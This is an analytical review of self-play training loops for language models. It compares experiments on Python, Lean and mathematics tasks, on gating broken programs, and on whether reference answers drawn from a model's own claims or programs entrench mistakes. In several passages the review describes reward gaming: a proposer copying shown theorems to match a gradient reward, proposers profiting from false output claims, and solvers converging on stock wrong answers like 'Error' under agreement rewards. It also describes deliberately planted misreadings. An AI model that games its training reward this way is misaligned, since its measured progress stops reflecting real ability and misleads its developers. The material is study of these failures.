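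In the coding experiment, the reference problems were 32 mathematics problems with known solutions, which the proposer never saw. Average accuracy with this reward was 1.5 points higher on coding and 2.7 points higher on mathematics than with Absolute Zero's. But the mathematics result varied by about 2.9 points between runs, and this reward was aimed at mathematics from the start. Computing the gradients also takes time, and after 69 GPU-hours of training with each reward, the lead was only 1.0 point on coding and 0.7 on mathematics.

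In Lean, the new reward led the proposer to write a new kind of useless task, a copy of the theorem it was shown. The solver had already proved that theorem, and the gradient of the proof served as g_ref, so the easiest way to match g_ref was to write the same theorem again. By round 75, 96% of the eligible proposals were close copies, many with only the names changed. Multiplying the reward by 1 minus the share of overlapping words brought this below 0.5%. With that correction, the solver proved as many targets in 93 rounds as it had in 150 with the difficulty reward, using 40% fewer GPU-hours. By round 150 the totals were close, at 2,031 and 2,010 targets, and each method was run only once.

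### Where an output can be computed

Optimization software can also supply a reference, as Python and Lean do. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to optimization problems, such as finding the cheapest production plan that meets a set of constraints. The proposer writes a description in words and a mathematical formulation, and commercial software computes the best achievable value from the formulation. Besides validity, the proposer's reward favors problems whose constraints share variables and can't be handled one at a time. Average accuracy across six benchmarks was 81.6% with this reward and 76.7% with a pass-or-fail reward. But the model solving the problem is given only the description, so the computed value is the right reference only if the formulation describes the same problem.

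Absolute Zero avoids that problem by showing the solver the code itself, but this limits it to a narrow range of tasks. It excludes programs that involve chance, and it can't cover questions about history or the quality of an argument, because no program computes the answers. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the web, simulators or the physical world could provide feedback for other kinds of task, but they didn't test any of these.

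Bailey and colleagues acknowledge that formal mathematics makes the proposer's job easier, because the Lean compiler can check a proof of any theorem the proposer writes. In most other fields, the proposer would also have to supply a way to mark the answers. They point out that people learn from problems they set themselves even though they judge their own solutions imperfectly, and suggest that self-play may not need perfect checking either. Their experiments all used Lean, so they don't test this.

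## An experiment that measured difficulty against the proposer's claims

Bailey and colleagues suggested that self-play might not need perfect checking. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu and colleagues tested a similar idea by building a loop like Absolute Zero's and removing the executor from different parts of it. In some runs, they measured a task's difficulty against the proposer's claimed output.

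### Seven runs on two kinds of task

The experiments use Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model released without training in following instructions. At each training step, the model writes 16 proposals for each of 8 prompts and makes 16 attempts at each of 8 tasks. Eight further attempts at each proposed task measure its difficulty. Training lasts up to 700 steps.

In the coding version, the solver predicts the output of a Python program. The other version uses a toy language with 15 operators for arithmetic, comparisons and if-then choices. For example, `MAX(SUB(x, y), ABS(y))` equals 7 when x is 2 and y is −5. Each valid expression has exactly one integer result, so if training also collapses in this version, the cause can't be random or ambiguous Python programs.

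Pu and colleagues also describe the toy language as having no pretraining prior, meaning that the model learned nothing about it from its original training text. This seems too strong, because the operators have familiar names such as `ADD` and `MAX`, and before self-play the model answers 53% of the toy test questions correctly, compared with 14% of the Python ones.

The runs differ in three ways:

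- **The proposer's reward** depends on difficulty measured against either the executor's output or the proposer's claimed output.
- **The solver's reward** is either an executor reward or an agreement reward.
- **The gate** is either on or off. For Python, it is the run-twice check described in the first section. For the toy language, an expression must give a result for all 25 combinations of x and y from −2 to 2. `DIV(x, y)` fails this test because y can be 0.

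The paper calls both claim-based difficulty and the agreement reward "intrinsic", but claim-based difficulty compares the solver's attempts with one answer from the proposer, while the agreement reward compares the attempts with each other. None of the runs rewards the solver for matching the proposer's claim, so the experiment can show whether false claims lead to a worse choice of tasks, but not whether the solver learns wrong answers from them.

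These choices allow eight combinations, and Pu and colleagues ran seven of them. The table shows the approximate share of test questions each model answered correctly late in training.

| Gate | Reference for difficulty | Solver's reward | Coding | Toy language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Before self-play* | | | 0.14 | 0.53 |
| On | Executor | Executor | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| On | Executor | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.63 |
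| On | Claimed output | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Off | Executor | Executor | near 0 | about 0.53 |
| Off | Claimed output | Executor | near 0 | about 0.53 |
| Off | Executor | Agreement | near 0 | 0.38 |
| Off | Claimed output | Agreement | near 0 | 0.18 |

With the gate on and an agreement reward for the solver, measuring difficulty against the proposer's claims instead of the executor's outputs made no visible difference in coding and lowered the toy score by 0.03. The toy test has only 150 expressions, so each score has a margin of about ±0.08. The 0.03 drop is well within the noise, and even the improvement from 0.53 to 0.60 is modest evidence of learning.

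The coding improvement is much larger. It is also surprising, because the agreement reward doesn't depend on whether an answer is right. One explanation is that when the right answer is already the most common one, rewarding agreement makes it more common still. Another is that a model without instruction training may score low at first partly because it doesn't give its answers in the expected form. Rewarding only the form of the answer would show how much this contributes, but none of the seven runs did this.

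### Why the claims may have done little harm

False claims can make easy tasks look hard, so measuring difficulty against the proposer's claims might guide it poorly. This problem might not have mattered in this experiment, for at least two reasons.

Difficulty estimates based on the proposer's claims can be wrong about how hard tasks are and still put them in roughly the right order. Suppose the proposer's claim is as accurate as one solver attempt, and an attempt matches a wrong claim only 2% of the time. By the pass-rate formula given earlier, tasks with true pass rates of 90%, 50% and 10% would have average measured pass rates of about 81%, 26% and 3%. All three tasks look harder than they are, but their order is unchanged. Pu and colleagues train with GRPO, which depends on how rewards compare within a group, so the order matters more than the level.

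This only works on average. Each task has a single claim, and if the claim about an easy task is wrong, the task counts as one of the hardest. Training could also make such claims more common, since the proposer gets more reward for them than for true ones.

The prompts Zhao and colleagues published for Absolute Zero include no instruction for the proposer to state its program's output. A loop that uses the proposer's claims has to add one, and how it does so could affect the result. A model that works through its program before answering will probably make fewer false claims than one that writes an output immediately after the code. It might also choose programs whose output it can already predict, which would make its claims more accurate than the solver's attempts.

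In *SAGE*, another self-play system, the task-setter predicts the solution to its own problem and earns a positive reward only if that prediction is right and the solver fails. In the Python version, execution checks the answers, so a false prediction about an easy program would earn no positive reward.

The other reason is that the proposer may have had little influence on the later part of training. Pu and colleagues' loop has a pass band as well as the gate, and they report that only about 0.7% of proposals entered the pool of training tasks late in training. With 128 proposals per step, that is roughly one new task per step.

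The run with executor references for both rewards improved quickly for about 160 steps, while the proposer was contributing new tasks. It improved more slowly until about step 440 by training on old tasks from the pool, then stopped improving. If the claim-based run followed a similar course, a poor proposer reward would have had only a short time to harm training.

This would fit the earlier results from Absolute Zero, where training the proposer added little to the solver's score. A run with a proposer that never trains would help separate the two explanations. If it also reached 0.67, that would be stronger evidence that the proposer matters little than that claims measure difficulty well.

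### How training collapses without the gate

With the gate off, programs that crash, time out or give different outputs on different runs can enter training. All four coding runs then fell to nearly zero, well below where the model started. The toy results suggest they did not all fail for the same reason.

#### When the solver's reward depends on agreement

An agreement reward can increase while accuracy falls. In the counting task from the first section, the right answer is 3. Suppose 12 of 16 attempts answer 1 and the other 4 answer 3. Each attempt that answers 1 earns 12/16 and each that answers 3 earns 4/16, so the update makes the wrong answer more likely. If this continues until all 16 attempts answer 1, the average reward rises from 0.625 to 1 while accuracy falls from 0.25 to 0.

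Pu and colleagues call this *catastrophic decoupling*. They track it with the gap between the solver's agreement and its accuracy, which grows from 0.375 to 1 in this example. In the toy-language run with claim-based difficulty and an agreement reward, the gap also rose without the gate but stayed near zero with it.

Broken programs probably make this failure more likely. A program that crashes has no correct output, but the solver can still get a high agreement reward if most of its attempts give the same answer, such as "Error". Training could then make that answer more common on programs that work, since a solver that always answered "Error" would get a perfect agreement reward.

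That strategy would earn just as much with the gate on. The gate may prevent it by excluding the programs on which the model is most likely to start giving a stock answer. If so, the runs show that training didn't reach this failure within 700 steps, though the failure would still have been rewarded. A longer run, or a model that starts with more shared mistakes, might fail this way even with a strict gate.

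#### When the executor marks the solver

Pu and colleagues attribute the collapse of the other two coding runs to programs with ambiguous outputs, such as those that print random numbers. Agreement on a wrong answer can't explain it, because those runs used an executor reward, which doesn't reward such agreement.

However, if no attempt can match the reference, every attempt earns 0 and GRPO makes no update. Training on such tasks wastes time but doesn't explain a drop from 14% to almost nothing.

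A lot therefore depends on what the executor reward compares an answer with when a program fails to run. If the reference is an error message or an empty output, the solver can earn rewards by predicting failure. It could then learn to predict failure for working programs too, which would produce a score near zero. This can't happen if no answer to a broken program can earn a reward.

The proposer's reward could also lead training to favor broken code. Unless the loop handles failures separately, a broken program that nobody can solve gets the same reward as the hardest valid one. Because the proposer and solver share weights, this training might also affect the solver.

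In the toy language, the executor reward requires an exact match with an integer, and an expression that divides by zero returns a rejection symbol instead. As long as the solver answers with integers, it can't earn a reward for a failed expression. Without the gate, the two runs with this reward stayed near their starting score. The Python comparison accepts a wider range of values, so more meaningless answers could earn a reward.

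This is only an inference from the setup, but Pu and colleagues could test it by repeating the coding runs without the gate, giving the solver no reward for any answer to a broken program, and checking whether accuracy still falls.

Pu and colleagues explain the toy result differently. They argue that the toy interpreter always gives an unambiguous result, so the gate is redundant when the executor marks the solver. But if the gate were redundant, the runs without it should have improved as much as the run with it, which reached 0.60. They stayed at about 0.53. The gate may have helped by keeping useless expressions out of training, although a difference of 0.07 is too small to be sure with this test.

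### Letting some broken programs through

Pu and colleagues also tested settings between a strict gate and no gate. They let each invalid program through with a fixed probability, the *leak rate*, and always admitted valid ones.

A leak rate of 5% raised the gap between agreement and accuracy on the training tasks from 0.16 to 0.44. Accuracy on similar test questions barely changed, from 0.674 to 0.668. It was still 0.651 at a leak rate of 20%, but fell to 0.004 at 40%. The problem was therefore visible in the training gap at a much lower leak rate than in test accuracy.

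Pu and colleagues also measured accuracy on a broader mixture that included easier questions and questions from outside the training domain. At a leak rate of 40%, the model scored 0.329 on the mixture, slightly above its starting score of 0.313, even though it could answer almost none of the questions like those it had trained on. A developer who looked only at the mixture score could have concluded that training had done no harm. The score fell below its starting point only at a leak rate of 70%, to 0.305 from 0.316 before training.

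The leak rate is not the share of broken programs in the training pool. That share also depends on how many broken programs the proposer writes. If v is the share of proposals that are valid and ε is the leak rate, the share of admitted programs that are invalid is

ε(1 − v) / (v + ε(1 − v))

This formula leaves out the pass band, but it shows how the share of broken programs among those admitted can grow as the proposer gets worse, even if the leak rate stays the same. With a leak rate of 5% and a proposer whose programs are 90% valid, about 0.6% of the admitted programs are broken. If the proposer deteriorates until 10% of its programs are valid, the broken share rises to 31%. With a leak rate of 40%, the same deterioration raises the broken share from 4% to 78%.

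Pu and colleagues describe a feedback cycle of this kind, in which broken tasks enter the pool and change what the proposer writes next. That could explain why accuracy fell sharply between leak rates of 20% and 40%. It also explains why the noise thresholds from experiments with fixed tasks don't carry over directly.

Pu and colleagues suggest that practicing old tasks from the pool kept test accuracy high while the training measurements got worse, though they say they have no formal account of this. The pool holds up to 16,384 tasks and discards the oldest first, so good tasks from early in training could keep helping for some time after the proposer starts writing bad ones.

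#### A result that may depend on luck

In another experiment, Pu and colleagues trained with a strict gate for 150 steps and then resumed with a leak rate of 5%, to see whether an established model could tolerate some broken programs. The run matched the strict version until step 400. At step 450, its accuracy on questions like the training tasks was 0.420, compared with 0.674 for the strict version. At step 500, the scores were 0.481 and 0.686.

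They conclude that relaxing the gate doesn't help even after training has stabilized. But the model that had the same 5% leak from the beginning scored 0.668, and it is hard to see why 150 steps of cleaner training before the leak would make the result so much worse. Resuming from a saved checkpoint may have had some effect, or two runs with similar settings may differ by about 0.2.

Repeated runs would help settle this. The paper's training settings list one random seed for deciding which broken programs leak through, and no repeats with other seeds. All four coding runs without the gate collapsed completely, which is unlikely to be chance, especially since runs with high leak rates collapsed similarly. Smaller differences between individual runs are much less certain.

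### Whether the gate matters more than the reward

Pu and colleagues conclude that the choice of training tasks matters more than how the loop rewards answers to them. The coding results fit this conclusion well. All three runs with the gate, two of which used an agreement reward, reached about the same accuracy, and all four runs without the gate collapsed.

This also means that weak rewards don't always cause collapse. With the gate on, the solver improved even when its reward never used the executor's output. Chen and colleagues' survey of self-improvement research describes what appears to be this experiment as showing that collapse is the default when either the gate or the grounding of the reward fails, but the results don't support that claim for a failure of grounding alone.

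Results in the toy language are more mixed. Without the gate, the runs with an executor reward stayed near 0.53, while those with an agreement reward fell to 0.38 and 0.18. None of the four runs had the gate, so the solver's reward determined whether the model held steady or collapsed. The claim that no reward is enough without the gate is therefore true here only if "enough" means that the model improves.

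The gate and the reward are also difficult to separate in practice. Absolute Zero uses one check for both, since a program that fails validation stays out of the pool and brings the proposer a penalty. The proposer also gets no reward for unsolved tasks. Pu and colleagues compare a strict gate with several rewards that lack these protections, so the experiment doesn't show that a better reward would fail without a gate.

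For example, suppose a loop admits every program, but gives the proposer −1 for a broken one and the solver no reward for answering it. Under GRPO, the solver would learn nothing from broken programs, and the proposer would learn to write fewer of them. This has much the same purpose as a gate, but the check is part of the reward. It would still waste solver attempts on broken tasks and might not work as well. None of the seven runs tests it.

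A strict gate may not always be enough, either. Zhao and colleagues briefly tried drawing the proposer's example programs from its most recent ones and reported potential collapse. They settled on choosing examples at random from the whole pool. They give few details, but their system already had a strict gate and executor rewards. This supports Pu and colleagues' broader view that the flow of data matters, but casts some doubt on the idea that checking whether programs run is enough.

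The contrived theorems in Bailey and colleagues' experiment are a milder case. Lean's strict checking didn't prevent them, although that solver did not collapse.

#### The gate also uses the executor

The run that used claim-based difficulty and an agreement reward, with the gate on, comes closest to a model that trains on its own judgment, because neither reward uses the executor's output. But the loop runs every program twice and discards the ones that fail, so it still depends on information from outside the model.

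The gate provides much less information than a reference answer. For the counting task, it confirms that the program runs and gives a consistent output, but not that the output is 3. The coding result suggests that this limited check can sometimes be enough to keep an agreement reward useful, though it doesn't suggest that the check is unnecessary.

This limits how far the result extends beyond code. In a loop that writes history questions, no interpreter can reject the unanswerable ones. A second model could judge whether each question makes sense, but it could make the same mistakes as the proposer and accept unanswerable ones. The leak experiment suggests that such mistakes could matter a good deal, though the tolerable error rate would probably differ between kinds of task.

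### The "Grounded Proposer Paradox"

Pu and colleagues found that, without the gate, coding runs with an agreement reward collapsed faster when they measured difficulty against the executor's outputs than when they measured it against the proposer's claims. They call this the *Grounded Proposer Paradox*, because giving the proposer access to correct outputs seems to make training less stable.

Their explanation is that an executor-based reward leads the proposer to write cleaner tasks. The solver's answers then agree more easily, and an agreement reward strengthens the shared answer whether or not it is right. Claim-based difficulty is noisier, so it leads the model toward the same failure more slowly.

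The toy-language results give some reason to doubt this. The run with executor-based difficulty ended at 0.38 and the run with claim-based difficulty at 0.18, so the proposer expected to do more damage did less. The difference of 0.20 is larger than the margin of error for comparing two runs on 150 test questions, which is about ±0.10. It could still come from chance differences in training, since the two coding runs with a 5% leak differed by about as much.

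The results don't strictly contradict each other, because a model can collapse sooner and still end with a higher score. But Pu and colleagues introduced the toy language to check whether their findings depended on peculiarities of Python. The growing gap between agreement and accuracy also appears in the toy language, though the final scores there don't support the idea that an executor-based proposer is worse.

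The explanation also depends on how the loop treats broken programs. If the executor-based reward gives the maximum score to a program that nobody can solve because it crashes, the reward would not obviously favor clean tasks. It would favor them only if broken programs earn less or if the pass band limits their influence.

Even if the effect is real, it wouldn't justify replacing the executor with claims. Both coding runs ended near zero, and both runs with the gate on reached about 0.67. The effect would matter mainly to someone who had an executor to measure difficulty but chose not to use it for the gate or the solver's reward.

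### The missing combination

Pu and colleagues didn't run the combination of claim-based difficulty, an executor reward for the solver, and the gate on. That would be the most direct test of whether a developer can safely use claimed outputs to choose tasks if they aren't used to reward the solver.

The closest evidence comes from the two gated runs with an agreement reward, where measuring difficulty against claims worked about as well as measuring it against executor outputs. An executor reward should be more reliable than an agreement reward, so it would be surprising if switching to it caused a collapse. The toy runs without the gate also support this, because the model stayed near its starting score whichever reference determined difficulty.

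A more likely problem is that training would stop being useful. If the proposer followed its incentive to make false claims about easy programs, the solver would answer correctly on every attempt and learn little.

To detect this, a developer could record the pass rate against both the claim and the executor's output. If the gap between the two pass rates grew during training, the proposer would be getting more reward from false claims rather than from harder tasks. This would require no extra solver attempts, and the gate already computes the correct output. A developer who has that output could also use it to measure difficulty, so claims would mainly be worth testing for use on tasks that have no executor.

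## An experiment that trained on the model's stated outputs

Pu and colleagues used the proposer's claims to measure difficulty but not to mark the solver's answers. Chauhan and colleagues ran one version of a loop that marked answers against the proposer's claims and another that used references from Python. Comparing the two versions is the closest thing to a direct test of what a model learns from its own stated outputs.

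The experiment tests whether self-play removes false beliefs, the paper's term for particular wrong answers that the model gives regularly. It doesn't measure overall accuracy.

### Two mistakes about Python

The model is Qwen3-4B-Base, which Pu and colleagues also used. Python 3 rounds a number that ends in .5 to the nearest even integer, so `round(54.5)` gives 54, but the model often mistakenly rounds away from zero and answers 55. Python 2.7 rounded this way, as Dickinson (2013) explained on Python's issue tracker in *Document round half to even rule for floats*. The model's original training text probably contains code for both versions.

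The other mistake is in division when one number is negative. In Python, `//` divides and rounds down, and `%` gives the matching remainder, so `-7 // 3` is −3 and `-7 % 3` is 2. The model often drops the fraction instead, as C does, which gives −2 and −1.

For each mistake, Chauhan and colleagues wrote 100 test questions where the false belief leads to a wrong answer, and sampled eight answers to each question. Before training, the model gave the answer implied by the false belief 61% of the time for rounding and 41% for division. On similar questions where the false belief leads to the right answer, such as `round(53.5)`, the model was almost always correct.

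### Four versions of the loop

Each round starts with 3,000 requests for tasks. About 30% name a topic related to one of the two mistakes, and the rest name neutral topics. For each request, the proposer writes a short program that prints one line and states what it will print. The solver sees only the program, reasons briefly and answers eight times. The loop keeps tasks where one to seven of the answers match the proposer's stated output, then fine-tunes the model on the matching solutions. The updated model writes the next round's tasks.

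The versions differ in the reference:

- The *unchecked* version uses the proposer's claimed output.
- The *checked* version also uses the claimed output, but drops the task if Python's output is different.
- The *execution* version uses Python's output and ignores the claim.
- The *control* also uses Python's output, but trains on no task where either false belief would change the answer.

None of them rewards the proposer for difficulty, so a false claim earns it nothing. The experiment therefore tests the effect of unintended errors in the reference, without a difficulty reward that could make errors more common.

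Chauhan and colleagues ran each version twice, with different random seeds, for three rounds per run. The table shows the share of answers that followed the false belief after the third round, with a slash between the results of the two runs.

| Version | Rounding | Division |
|---|---|---|
| *Before training* | 0.61 / 0.62 | 0.41 / 0.42 |
| Unchecked claim | 0.67 / 0.42 | 0.36 / 0.23 |
| Checked claim | 0.16 / 0.19 | 0.05 / 0.17 |
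| Execution | 0.04 / 0.04 | 0.10 / 0.06 |
| Control | 0.37 / 0.56 | 0.33 / 0.39 |

Execution almost eliminated the rounding mistake in both runs, and checked claims did nearly as well. With unchecked claims, the mistake ended up slightly more common in one run and clearly less common in the other.

The control makes the unchecked results harder to interpret. In the first run, the control's rounding mistake fell from 0.61 to 0.37 even though it never trained on a task that exposed the mistake. Training on unchecked claims did worse than the control in the first run and better in the second. The 95% intervals for the two unchecked rounding results, 0.60 to 0.74 and 0.34 to 0.49, don't overlap. They cover variation between test questions but not between runs, which was evidently larger.

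This is an unreviewed preprint from a small company, AltSlate Labs, and it covers one small model. Two runs per version are too few to establish whether unchecked claims are better or worse than no exposure. The ranking of the references is more believable, because unchecked claims left more of the false belief than checked claims or execution did in both runs and for both mistakes. Chauhan and colleagues report that several findings from the first run did not appear in the second, including the apparent strengthening of the rounding mistake, and they don't claim that false references entrenched it.

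### How often the claims were wrong

The paper follows the tasks from the first round of the first run and counts those where a false belief would change the output. There were 60 for rounding and 128 for division.

| | Rounding | Division |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed output was right | 22 | 47 |
| Claimed output followed the false belief | 14 | 5 |
| Claimed output was wrong in some other way | 24 | 76 |
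| Unchecked version trained on a true reference | 17 | 34 |
| Unchecked version trained on a false reference | 17 | 36 |
| Checked version trained on a true reference | 17 | 34 |
| Execution version trained on a true reference | 33 | 92 |

The claims were right 37% of the time for both kinds of task. They were also unreliable on tasks that involved neither mistake, where 43% of them differed from Python's output. The proposer often couldn't predict the output of a program it had just written, whatever the program was about.

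This helps explain why the unchecked version didn't simply make the rounding mistake worse. A correct attempt would match the reference on 22 of the 60 rounding tasks, and an attempt that followed the false belief would match it on 14, so training should slightly favor the right answer. If Python had computed the references, a correct attempt would match on all 60 tasks and a mistaken one on none. If the proposer had followed the false belief every time, only mistaken attempts would match, and training could only have reinforced the mistake.

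The lead of 22 to 14 is also sensitive to chance. If a proposer with the same error rates wrote another 60 tasks, the difference of 8 would typically rise or fall by about 6, so one run could easily get a useful signal while another gets almost none.

The pass band removed some of the false claims, as the formula for distorted pass rates predicts when the solver repeats only some of the proposer's errors. For rounding, it kept 17 of the 22 true claims and 17 of the 38 false ones. That raised the share of true references from 37% to 50%, so half the references used in training were still false.

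In that opening round, the checked and unchecked versions each trained on 17 true rounding references. The unchecked version also trained on 17 false ones, and on false references about other topics. By the end of the run, the share of answers expressing the false belief was 0.16 in the checked version and 0.67 in the unchecked one. The two versions wrote their own tasks after that round, so the opening counts can't explain the whole difference, but the false references seem to have offset much of the effect of the true ones.

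Division fits this account less well. Correct claims far outnumbered those that followed the false belief, 47 to 5, yet in the first run the unchecked version ended no better than the control. Most of the false claims were other kinds of error, and at least 31 of these got through the pass band because the solver had made the same error at least once in eight attempts. Fine-tuning on those attempts teaches faulty working, which may have weakened the correction without reinforcing the false belief.

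The claims matched the rounding belief on only 14 of 60 tasks, which is a little surprising given that the solver gave the answer implied by that belief on 61% of the test questions. The generated programs may involve more steps than the test questions, which would create more chances for error. The solver also reasons before it answers, and a proposer that states an output without reasoning would make more careless errors. Letting the proposer reason first might therefore make its claims more accurate but its remaining errors more like the solver's. The second effect could make the references worse on exactly the questions that both roles get wrong.

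### Whether larger models have the same problem

A 4-billion-parameter model is small, and a stronger one would presumably predict the outputs of simple programs better, but other models also have difficulty with this. *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation* (2025) had several models write unit tests from a description of what a program should do. Every model was worse at predicting a test's output than at writing its input. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the best tests, but even these were unreliable. Absolute Zero runs Python to get the outputs instead of having the model predict them.

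*Coding Triangle* (2025) measured how much a model's own tests can overstate the accuracy of its programs. When the model wrote both the inputs and the expected outputs, its measured accuracy was up to 40% higher than on the official tests. The excess was at most 5% when the model generated random inputs and correct solutions supplied the outputs. False outputs may not explain the whole difference, because a model that chooses its own inputs can also miss the difficult cases. But some programs passed all of the model's own tests on problems that the model couldn't solve at all.

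*The Token Games* (2026) had newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, set puzzles for one another. Proposers often lost, either because the opponent solved the puzzle or because they couldn't solve it themselves. GPT-5.5 won 97.6% of its rounds as solver but only 38.2% as proposer. Its losses as proposer include both kinds of failure, so they don't give an error rate for claimed outputs. Puzzles meant to defeat a strong opponent are also much harder than short practice programs. Still, the results suggest that a better model can get its own tasks wrong when it tries to make them difficult, which is what most self-play systems reward.

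### The claim as a filter

The checked version uses claims more safely. When a claim is false, the loop loses a task, but the claim never becomes a reference, so the solver can't be rewarded for repeating it.

In the opening round of the first run, the checked version had 763 training examples, compared with 1,769 for execution. The check alone would have kept about 55% of the tasks, but the checked version had only 43% as many examples as execution. Tasks whose output the proposer can predict are probably easier, so the solver is more likely to get them right on all eight attempts, in which case the pass band removes them too.

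The filter also discards many of the tasks that would teach the model most. It rejected 63% of the tasks that exposed one of the two mistakes, compared with 43% of the others. The execution version had 33 rounding tasks and 92 division tasks that could correct the model, while the checked version had 17 and 34. If the proposer had made a mistake on every task that exposed it, the check would have rejected every example that could correct that mistake.

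Despite this, the checked version did well. For division in the first run, it ended at 0.05, slightly better than execution's 0.10. It did worse in the other three comparisons, possibly because it lost the most useful tasks or because it had fewer examples. Training on Python's outputs for a random 43% of the examples would help show which explanation is right.

For programs like these, there is little reason to use the claim, because the check has already run the code. The loop can keep the task and use the output that Python computed. A checked claim makes more sense when a program can confirm an answer but can't easily find one. For example, a computer can multiply two proposed factors of a very large number almost instantly, but finding them may take far too long. A proposer that chose the factors first could supply a reference answer that the loop can verify quickly.

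### Wrong rules learned from correct references

Execution nearly removed the false beliefs on the questions designed to expose them, but the model sometimes learned another wrong rule instead. Chauhan and colleagues found these new rules by testing *neighbours*, similar questions where the old belief had led to the right answer.

For `-7 % 3`, dropping the fraction from the quotient leaves a remainder of −1, and adding the divisor gives the right answer, −1 + 3 = 2. The same correction works on every task that exposes the mistake, so a model could learn to add the divisor whenever the signs differ. That rule fails when the division is exact. For example, `-90 % 9` is 0, but the rule gives 9.

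After training, the checked and execution versions gave the divisor as the answer to 29–38% of these exact-division questions, up from 10% before training. In the first run, the execution version answered 49% of them correctly, compared with 63% for the model before training and 80% for the control.

The second run makes the cause less clear. The control gave the divisor 19% of the time, and its accuracy was 0.55, close to execution's 0.57. It had never trained on the corrective tasks, so they can't be the only source of the rule. Nothing similar happened with `//`, although the corrections there were equally one-sided. All versions scored at least 0.95 on exact divisions with that operator, up from 0.86 before training.

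Rounding produced a similar error in one run. In every task that exposed the rounding mistake, the right answer was rounded toward zero, as when 54.5 becomes 54. The rule "round .5 toward zero" therefore fits all of those tasks, but it wrongly turns 53.5 into 53 instead of 54. In the first run, the execution version applied this rule to 22% of the neighbours, up from 6% before training. In the second run, the figure was 7%.

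A third mistake, which the experiment didn't target, became more common. Python raises an error for `int("3.0")`, but the model sometimes gives 3 as the output. The rate of this mistake rose from 0.14 to between 0.19 and 0.38, depending on the version and run.

These errors appeared when Python computed the references, so replacing the model's claims with execution doesn't prevent them. A developer who tested only the questions the model used to get wrong would miss them. More training in this loop might not have corrected them, because the loop was running out of relevant tasks. In the first execution run, the number of tasks that exposed the rounding mistake fell from 60 in the first round to 20 in the third, and the number that exposed the division mistake fell from 128 to 24.

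### Stated answers in mathematics

A larger system also used claimed answers to reward the solver, with better results. In *Better LLM Reasoning via Dual-Play*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained two copies of the same model as a proposer and a solver. The proposer writes mathematics questions with answers, and the solver earns a reward for matching those answers, which no executor checks.

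The proposer's main reward is 1.1 minus the pass rate, plus a bonus for variety. It gets nothing if the pass rate is 0.2 or less, so at least two of the solver's six attempts must match its claimed output. This threshold is meant to discourage false claims, and the loop also keeps tasks below it out of the solver's training.

Zhang and colleagues tested the threshold by comparing claims from a 1.7-billion-parameter proposer with answers from GPT-5 mini, a stronger model. The two agreed on 31% of the tasks below the threshold and on 73% of those used for training. The threshold therefore removed many false claims, though around a quarter of the remaining claims were probably wrong.

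Agreement across all tasks rose from 50% at the start to 59% after 200 steps. It would have fallen if the proposer had learned to benefit from false claims. With 100 tasks sampled at each stage, the 9-point increase has a margin of error of about ±14 points, so it's better evidence against a large decline than for an improvement.

After initial training on the answer format, the solver averaged 24.6 on six mathematics benchmarks. Self-play raised the average to 38.3. When Zhang and colleagues instead gave random rewards, only to answers in the right format, the score still reached 32.2, so more than half of the gain didn't require information about which answers were right. The model's claimed outputs seem to account for the remaining gain of roughly 6 points.

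The reference answers also depended partly on outside sources. The proposer wrote each question after seeing a passage from a collection of mathematical texts, and at most stages more than half of its answers followed from the passage alone. The initial training also used examples that GPT-5 mini had checked. Without the passages, the 1.7B solver still reached 37.0, but a 4B solver fell from 51.2 to 46.2.

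Zhang and colleagues' results are compatible with the failure to correct Python mistakes reliably. Their filter left a smaller share of false references, and they measured average scores, which can rise while a particular mistake survives. They didn't track individual mistakes or compare the claimed outputs with an executor's, and Chauhan and colleagues didn't measure general ability. Neither experiment therefore shows whether a model can improve on benchmarks while training repeatedly on the same wrong answer.

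## Running the model's own program to get the reference

When a solver predicts the output of a Python program, it reads the same code that the executor runs. But many useful tasks are requests in ordinary language, which an executor can't run. The proposer can write a program for each request. If it misreads the request, as when it wrote `<` for "at most" in the first section, the reference produced by running the program will reflect the same mistake.

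Chauhan and colleagues tested this in the other half of their self-play experiment.

### A misreading planted on purpose

This version keeps the loop from the previous section but changes the tasks. The proposer writes a one-sentence specification, a program that implements it and one call to that program. The solver sees the specification and the call, but not the program.

Chauhan and colleagues first fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base to misread two phrases, so that they would know in advance which mistakes to look for. The model learned to take "at most n" as "less than n", and to count "the k-th smallest" from zero, as Python does when it indexes a list. Asked for the first smallest number in the list 4, 9, 2, the altered model would answer 4 instead of 2. Some fine-tuning examples were questions with answers, and others were specifications with programs that contained the mistake.

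They planted the misreadings at two strengths. On questions where the "at most" misreading leads to a wrong answer, the model followed it 92% of the time after strong planting and 75% after weak planting, up from 12% originally. The rate for the "k-th smallest" misreading rose from 5% to at least 99% at both strengths.

They then ran the loop with different references:

- **Own program:** Python runs the program that the proposer wrote.
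- **Unplanted model's program:** the model from before the planting reads the same specification and writes its own program, and Python runs that one on the same call.
- **Control:** the reference comes from the proposer's program, but training includes no tasks on either phrase.

The table shows the share of correct answers to the "at most" questions after three rounds.

| Run | Before the loop | Own program | Unplanted model's program | Control |
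|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong planting, first run | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.58 | 0.02 |
| Strong planting, second run | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Weak planting, first run | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.23 | 0.04 |
| Weak planting, second run | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.29 | 0.04 |

Running the proposer's own program to get the reference never helped. In the first round of one strongly planted run, 431 "at most" tasks had calls simple enough to check automatically, and the reference reflected the misreading on all 431. Audits of two other rounds found the same in 430 of 430 and 441 of 441 cases.

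Chauhan and colleagues describe this result as close to a manipulation check, a test that an experimental set-up worked, because the planting had taught the model to write such programs. The result therefore doesn't show how often ordinary misreadings reach a model's code, but it does show that once a misreading is in the code, running the code doesn't protect the reference answer from it.

With these references, the pass rates would also make a developer think the model had already mastered "at most". By the earlier formula, when every reference is wrong, the measured pass rate equals the chance that an attempt repeats the mistake. On the test questions, that would be about 92% for the strongly planted model, which was right 3% of the time. The pass band admitted only 22 of the 461 "at most" tasks in that first round, probably because all eight of the solver's attempts matched the reference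 on most of the others.

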